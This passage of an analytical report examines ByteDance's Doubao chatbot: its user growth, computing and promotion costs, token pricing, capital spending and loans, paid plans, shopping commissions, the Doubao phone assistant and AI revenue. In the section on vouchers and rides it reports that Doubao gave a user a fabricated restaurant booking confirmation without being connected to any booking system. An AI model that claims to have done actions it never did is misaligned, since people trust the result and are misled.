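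The Gala's contribution to Doubao's growth is harder to isolate. Doubao grew by just under 10 per cent a month between August and December 2025 and by 15 per cent a month between December and March. At the earlier pace it would have had about 300 million users in March instead of 345 million. On this rough estimate, the whole holiday campaign added about 45 million users, or one in eight of the March total.

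### Why Doubao and not another Chinese app

The absence of ChatGPT protected Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the start-ups as much as ByteDance, so it can't explain why Doubao was the one to benefit. Price can't explain it either. Doubao was free, but so was DeepSeek, and in February 2026 Alibaba was in effect paying people to use Qwen.

Companies differed in how long they could keep offering free answers. In July 2026 Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, attracted much attention, and Moonshot then restricted some consumer services because it was short of computing power. It gave priority to paying users, 杜 and 罗 report. A start-up can have a very good model and still be unable to serve everyone who wants to use it. ByteDance's ability to keep Doubao free as it grew helped it more than the price itself.

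Douyin is a stronger explanation, but it is weakened by the fact that other companies also own enormous apps. Tencent's WeChat is larger than Douyin. In the QuestMobile ranking for the first half of 2026, reported in 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), Alibaba's shopping app Taobao had 983 million monthly users, the payment app Alipay 952 million and Baidu's search app 640 million. If a large app were enough, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie should have done about as well as Doubao.

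People may be easier to recruit on Douyin than on Alipay or WeChat. They open Alipay to pay for something and WeChat to message someone, so an offer to try a chatbot interrupts them, but they open Douyin to browse. Tencent also had less need for a separate app, since it could offer AI inside WeChat. In March 2026 it launched ClawBot, a WeChat contact that passes users' requests to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, according to Fortune.

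Douyin only partly explains Doubao's growth. DeepSeek won more than 100 million users without owning a large app, and ByteDance's character app Maoxiang stayed small even though ByteDance also owned Douyin. Promotion evidently works much better for a product that people already want.

Fortune puts more weight on product design and on ByteDance's experience with consumers. The best evidence for this is how often people use the app, which advertising can't increase as easily as it can increase installs. In September 2026 the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times, or more than twice a day, according to 金融界. The average was 65.9 for DeepSeek, 38.7 for Yuanbao, 26.2 for Kimi, and fewer than 20 each for Qwen and Ernie. On the last day of that month 43 per cent of Doubao's monthly users opened the app, compared with 18 per cent of Qwen's.

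The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen, because its giveaways attracted people who wanted free food more than a chatbot. Some of them probably still open the app occasionally and lower its average. DeepSeek is a bigger problem for the design argument. Its app is much plainer than Doubao's, but people open it almost as often, so a friendly character and a long list of features are evidently not the only way to build a habit.

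JPMorgan analysts combined several of these explanations in January 2026. According to Caixin, they wrote that chatbots had become "good enough" for the mass market, so companies with very large platforms could now build AI into people's habits. This fits the timing better than any single cause, because ByteDance had Douyin all along but Doubao grew fastest only after its models improved. Douyin probably accounts for most of Doubao's reach, and the chatbot's design for much of why people stayed.

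### What "most used" leaves out

Doubao is far ahead of other standalone AI apps. QuestMobile estimates that 546 million people used at least one such app in September 2026, and that more than three-quarters of them used Doubao. Multiplying each app's users by the average number of times they opened it gives about 30 billion openings for Doubao that month and 8 billion for DeepSeek.

But more people used AI elsewhere. By the same estimates, which 杨 reports, 639 million people used AI features in other apps, such as WeChat and Alipay, and 783 million used AI from their phone's maker. These audiences overlap with Doubao's, and much of the use is very light. The phone makers' total includes software that offers suggestions without being asked. One such service, from OPPO, had 115 million users, some of whom may not have known they were using AI.

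Doubao's lead among chatbots is also a poor guide to how companies compare in AI for work. Tencent's WorkBuddy, an agent for office tasks, had 32.4 million monthly users in September, more than three times as many as Baidu's equivalent and four times as many as Alibaba's. Doubao has far more users, but a person who hands over a report or a spreadsheet relies on AI more heavily than someone who asks for a recipe.

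Companies can also change the ranking by changing what an existing app does. In March 2025, QuestMobile and iResearch both ranked DeepSeek ahead of Doubao, but another count put Alibaba's Quark ahead of both apps, with nearly 150 million monthly users worldwide, according to Jiang's *Alibaba’s Quark surpasses ByteDance’s Doubao, DeepSeek as China’s top AI app*. Quark had been a search and cloud storage service until Alibaba rebuilt it as an AI assistant, so many of its users got a chatbot in an app they already had, without looking for one.

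## What Doubao cost in computing, marketing and staff

ByteDance does not publish a budget for Doubao, and most users pay nothing. Reporters have learned much about the company's total AI spending, but only part of it goes to the chatbot, because the computers that run Doubao also run AI features inside Douyin, generate videos and serve Volcano Engine's business customers.

| Cost | Best available figure | Whose cost it is |
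|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | More than 200 billion yuan planned for 2026, possibly much more | All of ByteDance's AI |
| Training | Unknown | Every product that uses the models |
| Inference | Unknown, but the models process over 180 trillion tokens a day | Doubao's for answers in the app, otherwise other products' or customers' |
| Promotion | 1 billion yuan for the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, otherwise unknown | Mostly Doubao's, partly Volcano Engine's |
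| Pay | Unknown, for nearly 2,500 people | Doubao's for its product team, otherwise shared |

### The budget for chips and data centres

In December 2025 two people familiar with ByteDance's plans told the Financial Times that the company had tentatively planned 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, after 150 billion in 2025. About half was for advanced chips, according to *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, 2025). Caixin Global gives the same total but describes it as an AI budget that includes research and development. The descriptions do not quite match, because companies don't usually count researchers' pay as capital spending.

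Within five months, ByteDance had raised the plan to more than 200 billion yuan, Feng (2026) reported on 9 May in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. One of Feng's two sources gave the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips as reasons, so some of the extra money would cover higher prices rather than add computing power.

Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that ByteDance was discussing spending up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) for the year. Bloomberg called this more than double the previous year's spending, but it is more than three times the 150 billion yuan that the Financial Times gave for 2025. Bloomberg may have counted buildings and equipment that the Financial Times left out. The 200 billion yuan figure is safer because Feng's sources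 described it as a plan, while the $70 billion was still under discussion.

ByteDance's AI spending could reach $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good, according to media reports cited by 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, about ten times ByteDance's highest reported figure for that year.

Capital spending also differs from annual costs, because a company spreads the price of a server over the years it expects to use the machine. Assuming ByteDance uses its equipment for five years, 200 billion yuan of purchases would add 40 billion a year to its costs until about 2030. A chip that runs Doubao today may be used to train a video model next year, which makes it even harder to assign the cost to one app.

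### Why the bill grows with use

ByteDance pays for the chips and electricity used to generate each of Doubao's answers, usually even when two people ask the same thing. Long conversations cost more because the software resends all the earlier messages to the model with each new one. If someone asks ten questions in one chat, with 50 tokens in each question and 450 in each answer, the model processes 50 input tokens for the first question but 4,550 for the tenth, because that input includes the nine earlier exchanges. Over the whole chat, it processes 23,000 input tokens and generates 4,500.

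Engineers can avoid much of this repeated work with a cache, which stores the intermediate results from text the model has already processed so that the model can continue from there. The cache takes up expensive memory, so companies keep these results only for a limited time.

The ten questions could also cost far more if the model reasons at length before answering, since it produces the reasoning as tokens too. Volcano Engine reported in October 2025 that reasoning improved results by 31 per cent on average but made up only 18 per cent of use because it was slow and costly (*火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, reproduced by datayuan, 2025). Volcano Engine then let customers choose how long the model should reason. It said the low setting cut output tokens by 77.5 per cent without making the answers worse.

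### From 120 billion to 180 trillion tokens a day

When ByteDance launched the Doubao models in May 2024, they handled 120 billion tokens of text and 30 million pictures a day, according to Zhu Shenshen's *ByteDance enters the AI arena with cost-effective Doubao*. By early April 2026 the daily token count had passed 120 trillion, a thousand times as many. On 23 June, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced at a conference that it had passed 180 trillion, according to 李 (2026) in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*.

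| Date | Tokens processed per day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion |
| September 2025 | Over 30 trillion |
| April 2026 | Over 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | Over 180 trillion |

The last increase, from 120 to 180 trillion tokens, took less than three months. Doubao's monthly users were growing by only about 3 per cent a month then, so new users can't have been the main cause. Over the two years, the app's users grew about fifteenfold, while token use grew 1,500-fold. Tan attributed the growth to AI agents, programming and video production, all of which use far more tokens than a chat.

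Dividing 180 trillion tokens by the app's roughly 200 million daily users gives 900,000 tokens per person per day, enough for more than thirty of the ten-question chats described above. Doubao's average user spends only a few minutes a day in the app, so most of the tokens must come from something other than ordinary conversation.

Outside customers do not seem to account for most of the tokens either, at least in 2025. Public cloud services in China processed 1,944 trillion tokens that year, and Volcano Engine had 49.5 per cent of the market, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Its share comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, while ByteDance reported 12.7 trillion a day for March and 30 trillion for September. Unless the market figure leaves out a great deal, ByteDance itself used most of the tokens, in Doubao and its other products.

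The balance may have shifted since then. By June 2026, more than 200 companies were each using over a trillion tokens a year through Volcano Engine, twice as many companies as at the end of 2025.

### Low prices in 2024, higher ones in 2026

Volcano Engine began selling the Doubao models in May 2024 at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. According to Caixin Global, Tan said this was 99.8 per cent below the price of OpenAI's GPT-4. The comparison favoured ByteDance, because it implies a GPT-4 price of about 400 yuan per million tokens, and OpenAI released the much cheaper GPT-4o that same week. But ByteDance also described its price as 99 per cent below that of Chinese models for businesses, the models its customers were likely to consider.

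ByteDance had good reason to charge so little because it entered the market late. Alibaba had opened its models to business customers in April 2023, and Tencent had done so in September (TechNode, 2024). Companies that had already built their software around one of those models needed a reason to switch. Selling to businesses could also put ByteDance's spare chips to use, since the machines it had to own for evening chat traffic on its own apps were idle at other times.

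The 0.8 yuan price covered only input. Output costs more because the model can process many input tokens at once but must write its answer one token at a time. For each token it writes, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again. Serving many users together reduces this work per user but does not eliminate it.

In June 2025 Volcano Engine charged 0.8 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output with Doubao 1.6, and more when the input was longer than about 32,000 tokens, according to 环球网. A long input takes up more memory, and the model has to take more earlier text into account for each new word. A year later Doubao 2.1 Pro cost 6 yuan for input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output.

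| Model | Date | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output, yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.6, short inputs | June 2025 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro, short inputs | February 2026 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Doubao 2.0 Mini, short inputs | February 2026 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | June 2026 | 6 | 30 |

The prices for the two 2.0 models come from token-plan.pages.dev, an unofficial price list, and the dates beside them are the models' release dates.

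In June 2026, input for the best Doubao model cost seven and a half times the 2024 price, while the cheapest model had become even cheaper. Volcano Engine sold 2.1 Pro for programming and long tasks, which a company might otherwise pay a developer to do, and could charge more for these than for chatbot replies. Volcano Engine said the model's overall cost was still almost 80 per cent below that of Anthropic's leading models. It also sold 2.1 Turbo, a lighter version for heavy use, at half the price of Pro, according to 环球网.

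Few customers pay the full 6 yuan for most of their tokens. 张 reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* that the average price of 2.1 Pro in programming and agent work was 1.96 yuan per million tokens. Agents reread the same files and instructions at every step, so most of their input comes from the cache. A mix of 89 per cent cached input, 10 per cent new input and 1 per cent output would give almost exactly that average.

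### What 180 trillion tokens might cost

At 6 yuan per million tokens, 180 trillion tokens a day come to 1.08 billion yuan a day. At the cached price of 1.2 yuan they come to 216 million, and at the average of 1.96 yuan to about 353 million. None of these figures is the daily cost of Doubao.

They price every token as if 2.1 Pro had processed it, although Volcano Engine released that model the same day it announced the 180 trillion figure. Cheaper models almost certainly did much of the work. At Mini's input price, the same volume would come to 36 million yuan a day. The two simple calculations also leave out the higher price of output. The token count covers all use of the Doubao models by ByteDance and its customers.

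A list price can also be higher or lower than the cost of running a model, and large customers often negotiate discounts. Xiao reported in January 2025 that Doubao 1.5 Pro had a positive gross margin, so ByteDance was then apparently running that model for less than it charged. If this is still true of its successors, an answer costs ByteDance less than the list price, though sales may still not cover the cost of research.

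An inference bill of over a billion yuan a day, or 394 billion a year, does not fit a rough estimate based on ByteDance's hardware spending. The company's reported capital spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to at least 350 billion yuan. Spread over five years, that is 70 billion a year, or about 190 million a day, for all of its AI. Electricity, staff and rented computers would add to this, but some of the 2026 equipment was not yet running in June.

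For the app alone, the ten-question chat gives at least a sense of scale. With caching, it would cost about 0.165 yuan at the list prices of 2.1 Pro:

- 22,500 cached input tokens at 1.2 yuan per million come to 0.027 yuan.
- 500 new input tokens at 6 yuan per million come to 0.003 yuan.
- 4,500 output tokens at 30 yuan per million come to 0.135 yuan.

If each of 200 million daily users had one such chat, the chats would cost ByteDance 33 million yuan a day at those prices, or less than 3 million with Mini and no caching. Voice calls, pictures, video and long reasoning would add to the total, so the true figure could be well above this range. Even the low estimate exceeds the app's income, which LatePost put at less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

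### Training compared with answering

Training is probably no longer the main cost of an AI service as large as Doubao. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as just processing it, because training also involves calculating how to adjust the model's parameters.

If Seed pretrained a model on 60 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a Chinese company, the run would take about as much computation as processing 180 trillion tokens with the same model, which is one day's volume. This understates training relative to use, because ByteDance handles much of the daily volume with smaller models or from the cache. Even if that cut the day's computation tenfold, the training run would equal only ten days of use.

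But Seed does much more than one training run per model. It tests ideas on smaller models, repeats failed runs and has models attempt problems many times to teach them to reason. It also trains models for video, voice and robotics that have little to do with answering questions in Doubao. The 10-trillion-parameter model it is reportedly training will need far more computing per token than any model now in the app, though only part of that cost should count toward Doubao.

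### Chips that ByteDance may not buy

By 2023, ByteDance had secured over 100,000 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*. The American and Chinese governments have since limited which chips it can add. American export controls keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China. In December 2025 President Trump said he had eased the rules for the H200, a previous-generation chip. The Chinese government wants to protect its own chip industry, and Feng reported that it still had not allowed companies to buy the H200 in May 2026.

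SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance was expected to lease more data centres abroad, where it could use better chips without importing them. Lease payments are a running expense, so they may come on top of the capital budget.

The United States has since restricted this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires companies to get a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule probably affects Seed's training more than Doubao's daily running, because training can take place anywhere, while ByteDance has practical and legal reasons to answer mainland users from data centres in China. Slower training would later leave the app with weaker models.

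In China, ByteDance has given Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, which protects it from further American restrictions and is also what Beijing wants. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* reports that Seed had completed pretraining of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips by December 2026. This is real progress, because pretraining is a harder test of chips and software than inference, but it does not show that the same chips could train the 10-trillion-parameter model at a reasonable cost.

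ByteDance is also designing its own chips, based on Arm and RISC-V, two standard sets of basic instructions for processors, and using Qualcomm parts for inference, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). A custom chip can leave out features a particular job does not need, and the buyer saves Nvidia's profit margin. Designing one costs a lot before the first chip works, so it pays only for companies that need very large numbers of chips. ByteDance, which has 180 trillion tokens to process every day, is one of them. It still has to find a factory to make the chips, and export controls limit its choice of factory too.

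### Promotion and pay

Promotion is the cost most clearly attributable to Doubao, but it was small next to computing. ByteDance's 1 billion yuan for the Spring Festival Gala was about 0.5 per cent of its 2026 capital budget, and it also advertised Volcano Engine. In Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*, Lv says China's internet companies spent billions of yuan to win consumers for their AI products. Doubao accounted for less of this spending than Tencent's Yuanbao, at least in 2025.

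The free slots on Douyin are harder to price. As an invented example, if ByteDance gave up 10 yuan of advertising income for each of 400 million users, it would have lost 4 billion yuan over three years. Some users came by word of mouth and cost nothing, while others may have needed many advertisements before installing the app. Even if ByteDance spent 10 billion yuan on promotion in total, that would be one-twentieth of its capital budget for 2026 alone.

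Pay also looks small by comparison. Pandaily counts nearly 2,500 employees in Flow, Seed and a third AI division called Stone. If they earn an average of 2 million yuan a year, which is a guess, their pay totals about 5 billion yuan. Most of them do not work only on Doubao, since Seed's models serve many other products.

In November 2025 ByteDance added a virtual-share plan for Doubao staff. Virtual shares entitle employees to a payment based on the value the company assigns to a business, without making them part-owners. Employees usually have to stay for some years to receive it. Ordinary ByteDance shares are a weak incentive for chatbot staff because their value depends mostly on Douyin and TikTok. A plan tied to Doubao rewards staff for the app's own success and gives them a reason to turn down competitors' offers, which mattered because ByteDance was losing AI engineers to Tencent.

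ByteDance pays little for such shares at first but may owe a great deal later if Doubao's value rises. Under a plan that pays out the increase, someone with 10,000 virtual shares could be due 2 million yuan if the company raised Doubao's value from 100 to 300 yuan per share. ByteDance would then be paying for work done years earlier.

### The effect on profit and the loan of September 2026

ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, although revenue rose by around 30 per cent. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* attributes these figures to three people who knew the results. ByteDance declined to comment. Its net margin, the share of revenue left as profit, fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 21 per cent in 2024 and about 16.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to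 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

If profit had grown as fast as revenue, it would have been between $26 billion and $29 billion. The shortfall of $6 billion to $9 billion is a rough upper limit on how much the growth in AI spending cost ByteDance in those six months, because other expenses probably rose too, since TikTok was expanding its online shop in the United States. Doubao's part of the shortfall is smaller still, because the AI spending also paid for video models and the cloud business, which helped bring in about $4 billion a year in AI revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*.

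Reports of ByteDance's profit for 2025 conflict. Bloomberg's sources put it at roughly $50 billion. But 第一财经, the Chinese business outlet that published *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (吕, 2026), ran a headline in April saying that net profit had fallen by more than 70 per cent. A fall that large from the $33 billion reported for 2024 would leave less than $10 billion. The half-year figures fit Bloomberg's number much better, since they imply a profit of more than $20 billion for the first half of 2025 alone. The two reports may use different definitions of profit. For example, a large accounting charge can reduce net profit without using any cash.

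At $70 billion, capital spending would exceed even the higher profit figure, so ByteDance needed money from other sources. It had already agreed to sell the game studio Moonton for $6 billion. By 3 September 2026 it had arranged a bank loan of $29.6 billion, almost three times what it had borrowed abroad in 2024. It had asked for $20 billion, but the banks offered more than $30 billion. The loan was still unsigned because the banks were confirming their shares of it.

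ByteDance will pay 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight lending in dollars, on the $29.6 billion loan, compared with 0.85 points on its previous foreign loan. The lower margin saves about $50 million a year. The banks evidently did not see the fall in profit as a serious danger, understandably, since ByteDance had just earned $20 billion in six months. But they were lending against Douyin and TikTok, so their confidence is not evidence that Doubao will cover its costs. Wu and Olcott report that some people consider the company's AI spending a big gamble.

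The loan is officially for "general corporate purposes", so it can't count as a cost of Doubao either. Dina expects the money to go mostly into data centres. The loan runs for three years, extendable to five, and ByteDance will have to repay it at about the earliest time Zhang Yiming expects Seed to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

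## Paid plans, shopping and the reorganisation of ByteDance around Doubao

In the first half of 2026 Doubao used computing worth tens of millions of yuan a day and earned less than 1 million, according to LatePost figures cited in 龙's *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*. 字母榜's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026) adds that almost all of that income was commission on goods people bought through the app. ByteDance has since introduced subscriptions, more things to buy inside the app and an agent for office work. It has also put the teams behind several other products under the head of Doubao.

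### Subscriptions

ByteDance first showed prices for Doubao subscriptions in early May 2026, when it listed three plans on the chatbot's page in Apple's App Store. It officially announced a "professional edition" on 3 June and launched it on 24 June.

Free users can still chat, search the web and ask about pictures and files without limit. They get a limited allowance of functions that need more computing, such as video generation, presentations and an "expert mode" for difficult questions. ByteDance hopes frequent users of these functions will pay when they reach the limit. During a test in June, some users received an offer to subscribe while using expert mode, according to *豆包专业版开启灰度测试，高级版年费5088元* (杨, 2026).

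| Plan | Yuan per month | Yuan per year | Allowance for expert mode and similar functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68 | 688 | At least 5 times the free allowance |
| Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 | 4 times Standard |
| Premium | 500 | 5,088 | 10 times Standard |

Subscribers also get priority at busy times. For office tasks, they use Doubao 2.1 Pro, while free users get the lighter 2.1 Turbo, according to Securities Daily's *豆包专业版开启分层付费订阅 国产大模型商业化提速* (2026). University students can get the Standard plan for 38 yuan a month.

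龙 notes that Standard costs about half as much as ChatGPT Plus, which costs roughly 135 yuan. But few people in mainland China can choose between the two. Kimi, whose cheapest plan costs 49 yuan, is a closer competitor, and the basic functions of Qwen and Yuanbao are free.

The main attraction of the paid edition is its office-task mode, an agent that can work with the files, browser and programs on a user's computer with the user's permission. 龙 describes Doubao sorting a folder, finding the text for a particular date in a document and scheduling it as a post on the microblogging site Weibo. A free chatbot could have written the post, but the user would have had to do the rest.

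凤凰网 interviewed some of the first subscribers. Qi Xuan, a blogger, uses Doubao to review competing accounts' articles every two weeks. The free version sometimes missed articles. The paid one worked several times faster, and she found no omissions when she checked. But her usage allowance ran out after a few tables, and she had to wait hours for more. An online retail worker on the 200-yuan plan said it helped her earn at least 2,000 yuan more a month from a sideline in product reviews. A chemistry teacher liked the virtual experiments Doubao designed for his classes but thought even 68 yuan was a lot to pay. The two who could put a value on the time saved seemed more comfortable with the price, but little can be inferred about other users from three people who had all chosen to pay.

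ByteDance has not published the number of subscribers or its income from them. Morgan Stanley estimated that subscriptions could bring in between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year. The low figure assumes that 0.3 per cent of 345 million monthly users pay, and the high figure assumes that 3 per cent of 525 million do. Both imply a little under $100 (roughly 650 yuan) per subscriber per year, which is slightly less than a year of the cheapest plan, so the bank seems to expect little revenue from the two more expensive plans.

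Even the top of that range may not be enough to pay for the free service. If computing costs 30 million yuan a day, which is only one possible reading of "tens of millions", ByteDance would need over 13 million people on the 68-yuan plan to cover it, or about 3 per cent of Doubao's users in September. It would also have to pay for the extra computing that these subscribers use.

Only 9.8 per cent of Chinese users had ever paid for AI, according to a 2026 survey by the Tencent Research Institute. People in China are willing to pay an average of 48.3 yuan a month for it, according to *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026), a commentary on the launch from the Chinese business site Huxiu. The commentary also argues that Doubao's paid functions don't suit its audience. Students and older people make up much of its user base and rarely need an agent that fills in spreadsheets, while many professionals who do need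 one consider Doubao too weak. Huxiu writes that ByteDance did not make the share of paying users a core target for 2026, which would be sensible if the company shared these doubts.

A bigger danger was that charging would drive away free users. In a poll of 90,000 people, 43 per cent said they would stop using Doubao if it charged. Aicpb then counted 330 million monthly users for May, about 6 million fewer than in April and the first fall since the app became large. Several Chinese outlets linked the fall to the new prices. A commentary on 凤凰网 objected that nobody could buy the professional edition yet, and suggested that competition and disappointment with the model might have contributed. Some people may also have believed that the whole app would soon cost money.

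The fall did not last. QuestMobile put Doubao at a record 382 million users in June, when subscriptions went on sale. The two firms count differently, so their figures do not show how many people came back, but they rule out a mass departure.

### Shopping through Douyin

Doubao's older source of income is shopping. 钛媒体 describes a user who asks for a light down jacket for under 2,000 yuan. Doubao turns the request into search terms and filters. Douyin's online mall supplies the products, and Douyin handles the order, payment, delivery and returns. The merchant pays a commission on the sale, so ByteDance earns money without charging the user.

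ByteDance first put links to Douyin's mall in Doubao's answers, then added ordering, payment and order tracking so that people could complete a purchase without leaving Doubao. In April 2026 it put a shopping function called "Doubao helps you choose" in the navigation bar, and in May it replaced this with "Ask Doubao before you buy". By then, 字母榜 writes, users had to pay close attention to notice Douyin's part in a purchase.

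On 24 November it came to light that ByteDance was testing a "Doubao Shopping" entry in the app's side menu, which loads products from Douyin's mall. Users have to connect a Douyin account to see full prices and stock or place an order. This is a small obstacle for most people, since they already use Douyin, but it shows how much Doubao still relies on the older app to sell anything.

The commission on one sale can cover the cost of hundreds of chats, but very few chats end in a sale. At a hypothetical commission of 5 per cent, a 1,500-yuan jacket would bring in 75 yuan. That would cover about 450 ten-question chats at 0.165 yuan each, the estimate from Volcano Engine's list prices. At the same commission, daily income below 1 million yuan would mean that Doubao sold less than 20 million yuan of goods a day, or less than 0.1 yuan for each of its 200 million daily users.

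These figures may over- or understate what shopping is worth to ByteDance. Someone who buys a jacket through Doubao might have bought it on Douyin anyway, in which case the company has gained nothing. But someone who gets advice from Doubao and later buys on Douyin may not count towards Doubao's income. 钛媒体 expects most of the benefit to appear as higher sales on Douyin. It adds that people there mostly buy on impulse, after seeing a product in a video. Doubao could help Douyin win customers who already know what they want and now tend to search on Alibaba's Taobao.

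Commission also gives ByteDance a reason to recommend the products that pay it most. Search engines and online shops have the same conflict of interest, but they usually label advertisements, and shoppers can see the other results. A chatbot may name only two or three jackets, in a friendly tone that sounds impartial, and if it leaves out a good one, the user may never learn about it. There is no evidence that Doubao favours merchants who pay more, but the temptation to do so will grow as long as subscriptions cover so little of its cost.

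### Vouchers, rides and a false booking

A user once asked Doubao to reserve a table and got what looked like a confirmation, including instructions to give the time and number of guests on arrival. The restaurant had no such reservation, because Doubao had written the message without being connected to a booking system. Customer service said the app could not yet make bookings or purchases for users, according to 凤凰网.

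To sell services, ByteDance therefore has to connect the chatbot to companies that can provide them. By June 2026 it had added group-buying, according to TechNode's *Bytedance’s Doubao expands into ride-hailing with in-app taxi beta test* (2026). In China, group-buying now mostly means discount vouchers that customers buy on their phones and redeem at a restaurant, cinema or hairdresser. Douyin already has a large group-buying business. ByteDance presumably takes a share of each voucher's price, as it does with goods, but it has not published any results.

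The taxi test with Caocao began the same month. ByteDance could earn a fee on every fare, but its terms with Caocao aren't public. ByteDance may have taken little or no fee during the test to find out whether people want to order a car this way. Few users had access, so rides cannot have added much to Doubao's income that summer.

Caocao had a good reason to cooperate, since any ride booked through Doubao might otherwise have gone to Didi, its much larger competitor. Companies that already have the customers have less to gain from an intermediary, and some had shown this six months earlier.

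### The Doubao phone and WeChat

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance released the Doubao Phone Assistant on a test model of the nubia M153, a phone made by ZTE. The first 30,000 phones cost 3,499 yuan each and sold out within a day, according to jeffxiong's commentary *When AI Wants to Be Your New Portal*. Resellers soon asked for up to 7,999 yuan.

Phones normally prevent one app from controlling another, but the Doubao assistant was part of the phone's system software and had the access to do so. A model called UI-TARS identified the buttons and text fields on the screen and chose the next step. The software then imitated a tap or swipe, and the process repeated with the new screen until the task was done. The assistant could compare the price of a kettle in several shopping apps, apply a coupon and place the order without the shops having to build a connection for it or agree to its use.

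App companies could still block the assistant. On the evening of 2 December, users reported that WeChat had suspended their accounts because of an "abnormal login environment". By the next day, apps from several banks and Alibaba also would not work on the phone. On 5 December ByteDance withdrew the assistant's functions for financial operations, games and collecting reward points in other apps.

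jeffxiong explains the reaction mainly by money. A shopping app earns from advertisements and recommendations that people see while they browse, and an assistant that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips them all. If people got used to asking Doubao first, ByteDance would also gain influence over which shop they bought from. WeChat had kept the assistants of Huawei and Xiaomi away from its core functions since April 2024, so it was not reacting only to an old rival.

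The companies had a reasonable security argument too. To a banking app, a helpful assistant that reads the screen and taps buttons looks much like malware doing the same. A bank that allows such assistants may therefore fail to stop malware and have to compensate customers. The argument is weaker for price comparisons than for bank transfers, but WeChat also handles payments.

The phone itself was a small business. Buyers paid about 105 million yuan for all 30,000 phones, and ZTE presumably kept much of that. ByteDance might have earned income from purchases across other companies' apps, but payment was probably among the functions it had to give up.

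A second Doubao phone, again made by nubia, came out on 16 September 2026. Its assistant works with other companies' agents from within the system software instead of relying on taps, and succeeds much more often, according to 字母榜, which gives no figures. An agent can take a request for a kettle under 200 yuan as text and return a list, so there is no screen to misread. This requires the other company to provide such an agent and let Doubao use it. ByteDance has made the assistant more reliable but probably also easier to refuse, since a company that does not want Doubao as an intermediary can keep its agent closed.

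### $4 billion of AI revenue

On 30 July 2026 ByteDance said its large-model business had annual recurring revenue of $4 billion, according to 财新网's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). The figure is a projection from customers' average use in July, when revenue was about $333 million, and assumes that use and prices stay the same for a year. Actual revenue over the previous twelve months was almost certainly lower, because use had been growing fast.

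ByteDance did not break the figure down, but the word "use" suggests that it is mainly what Volcano Engine charges businesses for tokens, pictures and video. Volcano Engine has more than 1.1 million customers, including individuals. 字母榜 lists banks, the coffee chain Luckin and several car makers among the users of Doubao models. Deepal, for example, is putting one into an electric car to plan routes and respond to the driver's voice.

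The free app can only have contributed a small part of the $4 billion (roughly 27 billion yuan). It earned less than 1 million yuan a day, or less than 365 million a year, which is under 1.4 per cent of the total. Subscriptions had been on sale for only five weeks. It is unclear whether the total includes Feishu, which earns more than 3 billion yuan a year, mostly from office software rather than AI models.

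The figure also fits the earlier evidence that ByteDance uses most of its tokens itself. Revenue of 27 billion yuan a year is 74 million a day. At 1.96 yuan per million tokens, the average price of Doubao 2.1 Pro in programming and agent work, that would buy about 38 trillion tokens, a fifth of the 180 trillion that the models processed daily in June. This is only a rough check, because customers who chose cheaper models would have bought more tokens, and those who generated video would have spent part of their money on that instead.

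Revenue of $4 billion is about 13 per cent of the 200 billion yuan planned for AI chips and data centres in 2026, and less than 6 per cent of the $70 billion under discussion. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the equipment will last for several years. But the revenue also has to cover electricity, staff and model training.

ByteDance said it earned more from its models than all other Chinese model companies together. American companies earn far more. In May 2026 OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $24 billion and Anthropic $47 billion, according to data in 凤凰网, although Anthropic's app had only 36 million monthly users, about a ninth as many as Doubao. Anthropic sells mostly to programmers and businesses, and ByteDance was about to reorganise itself to sell more to those customers.

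### Feishu, TRAE and Coze join Doubao

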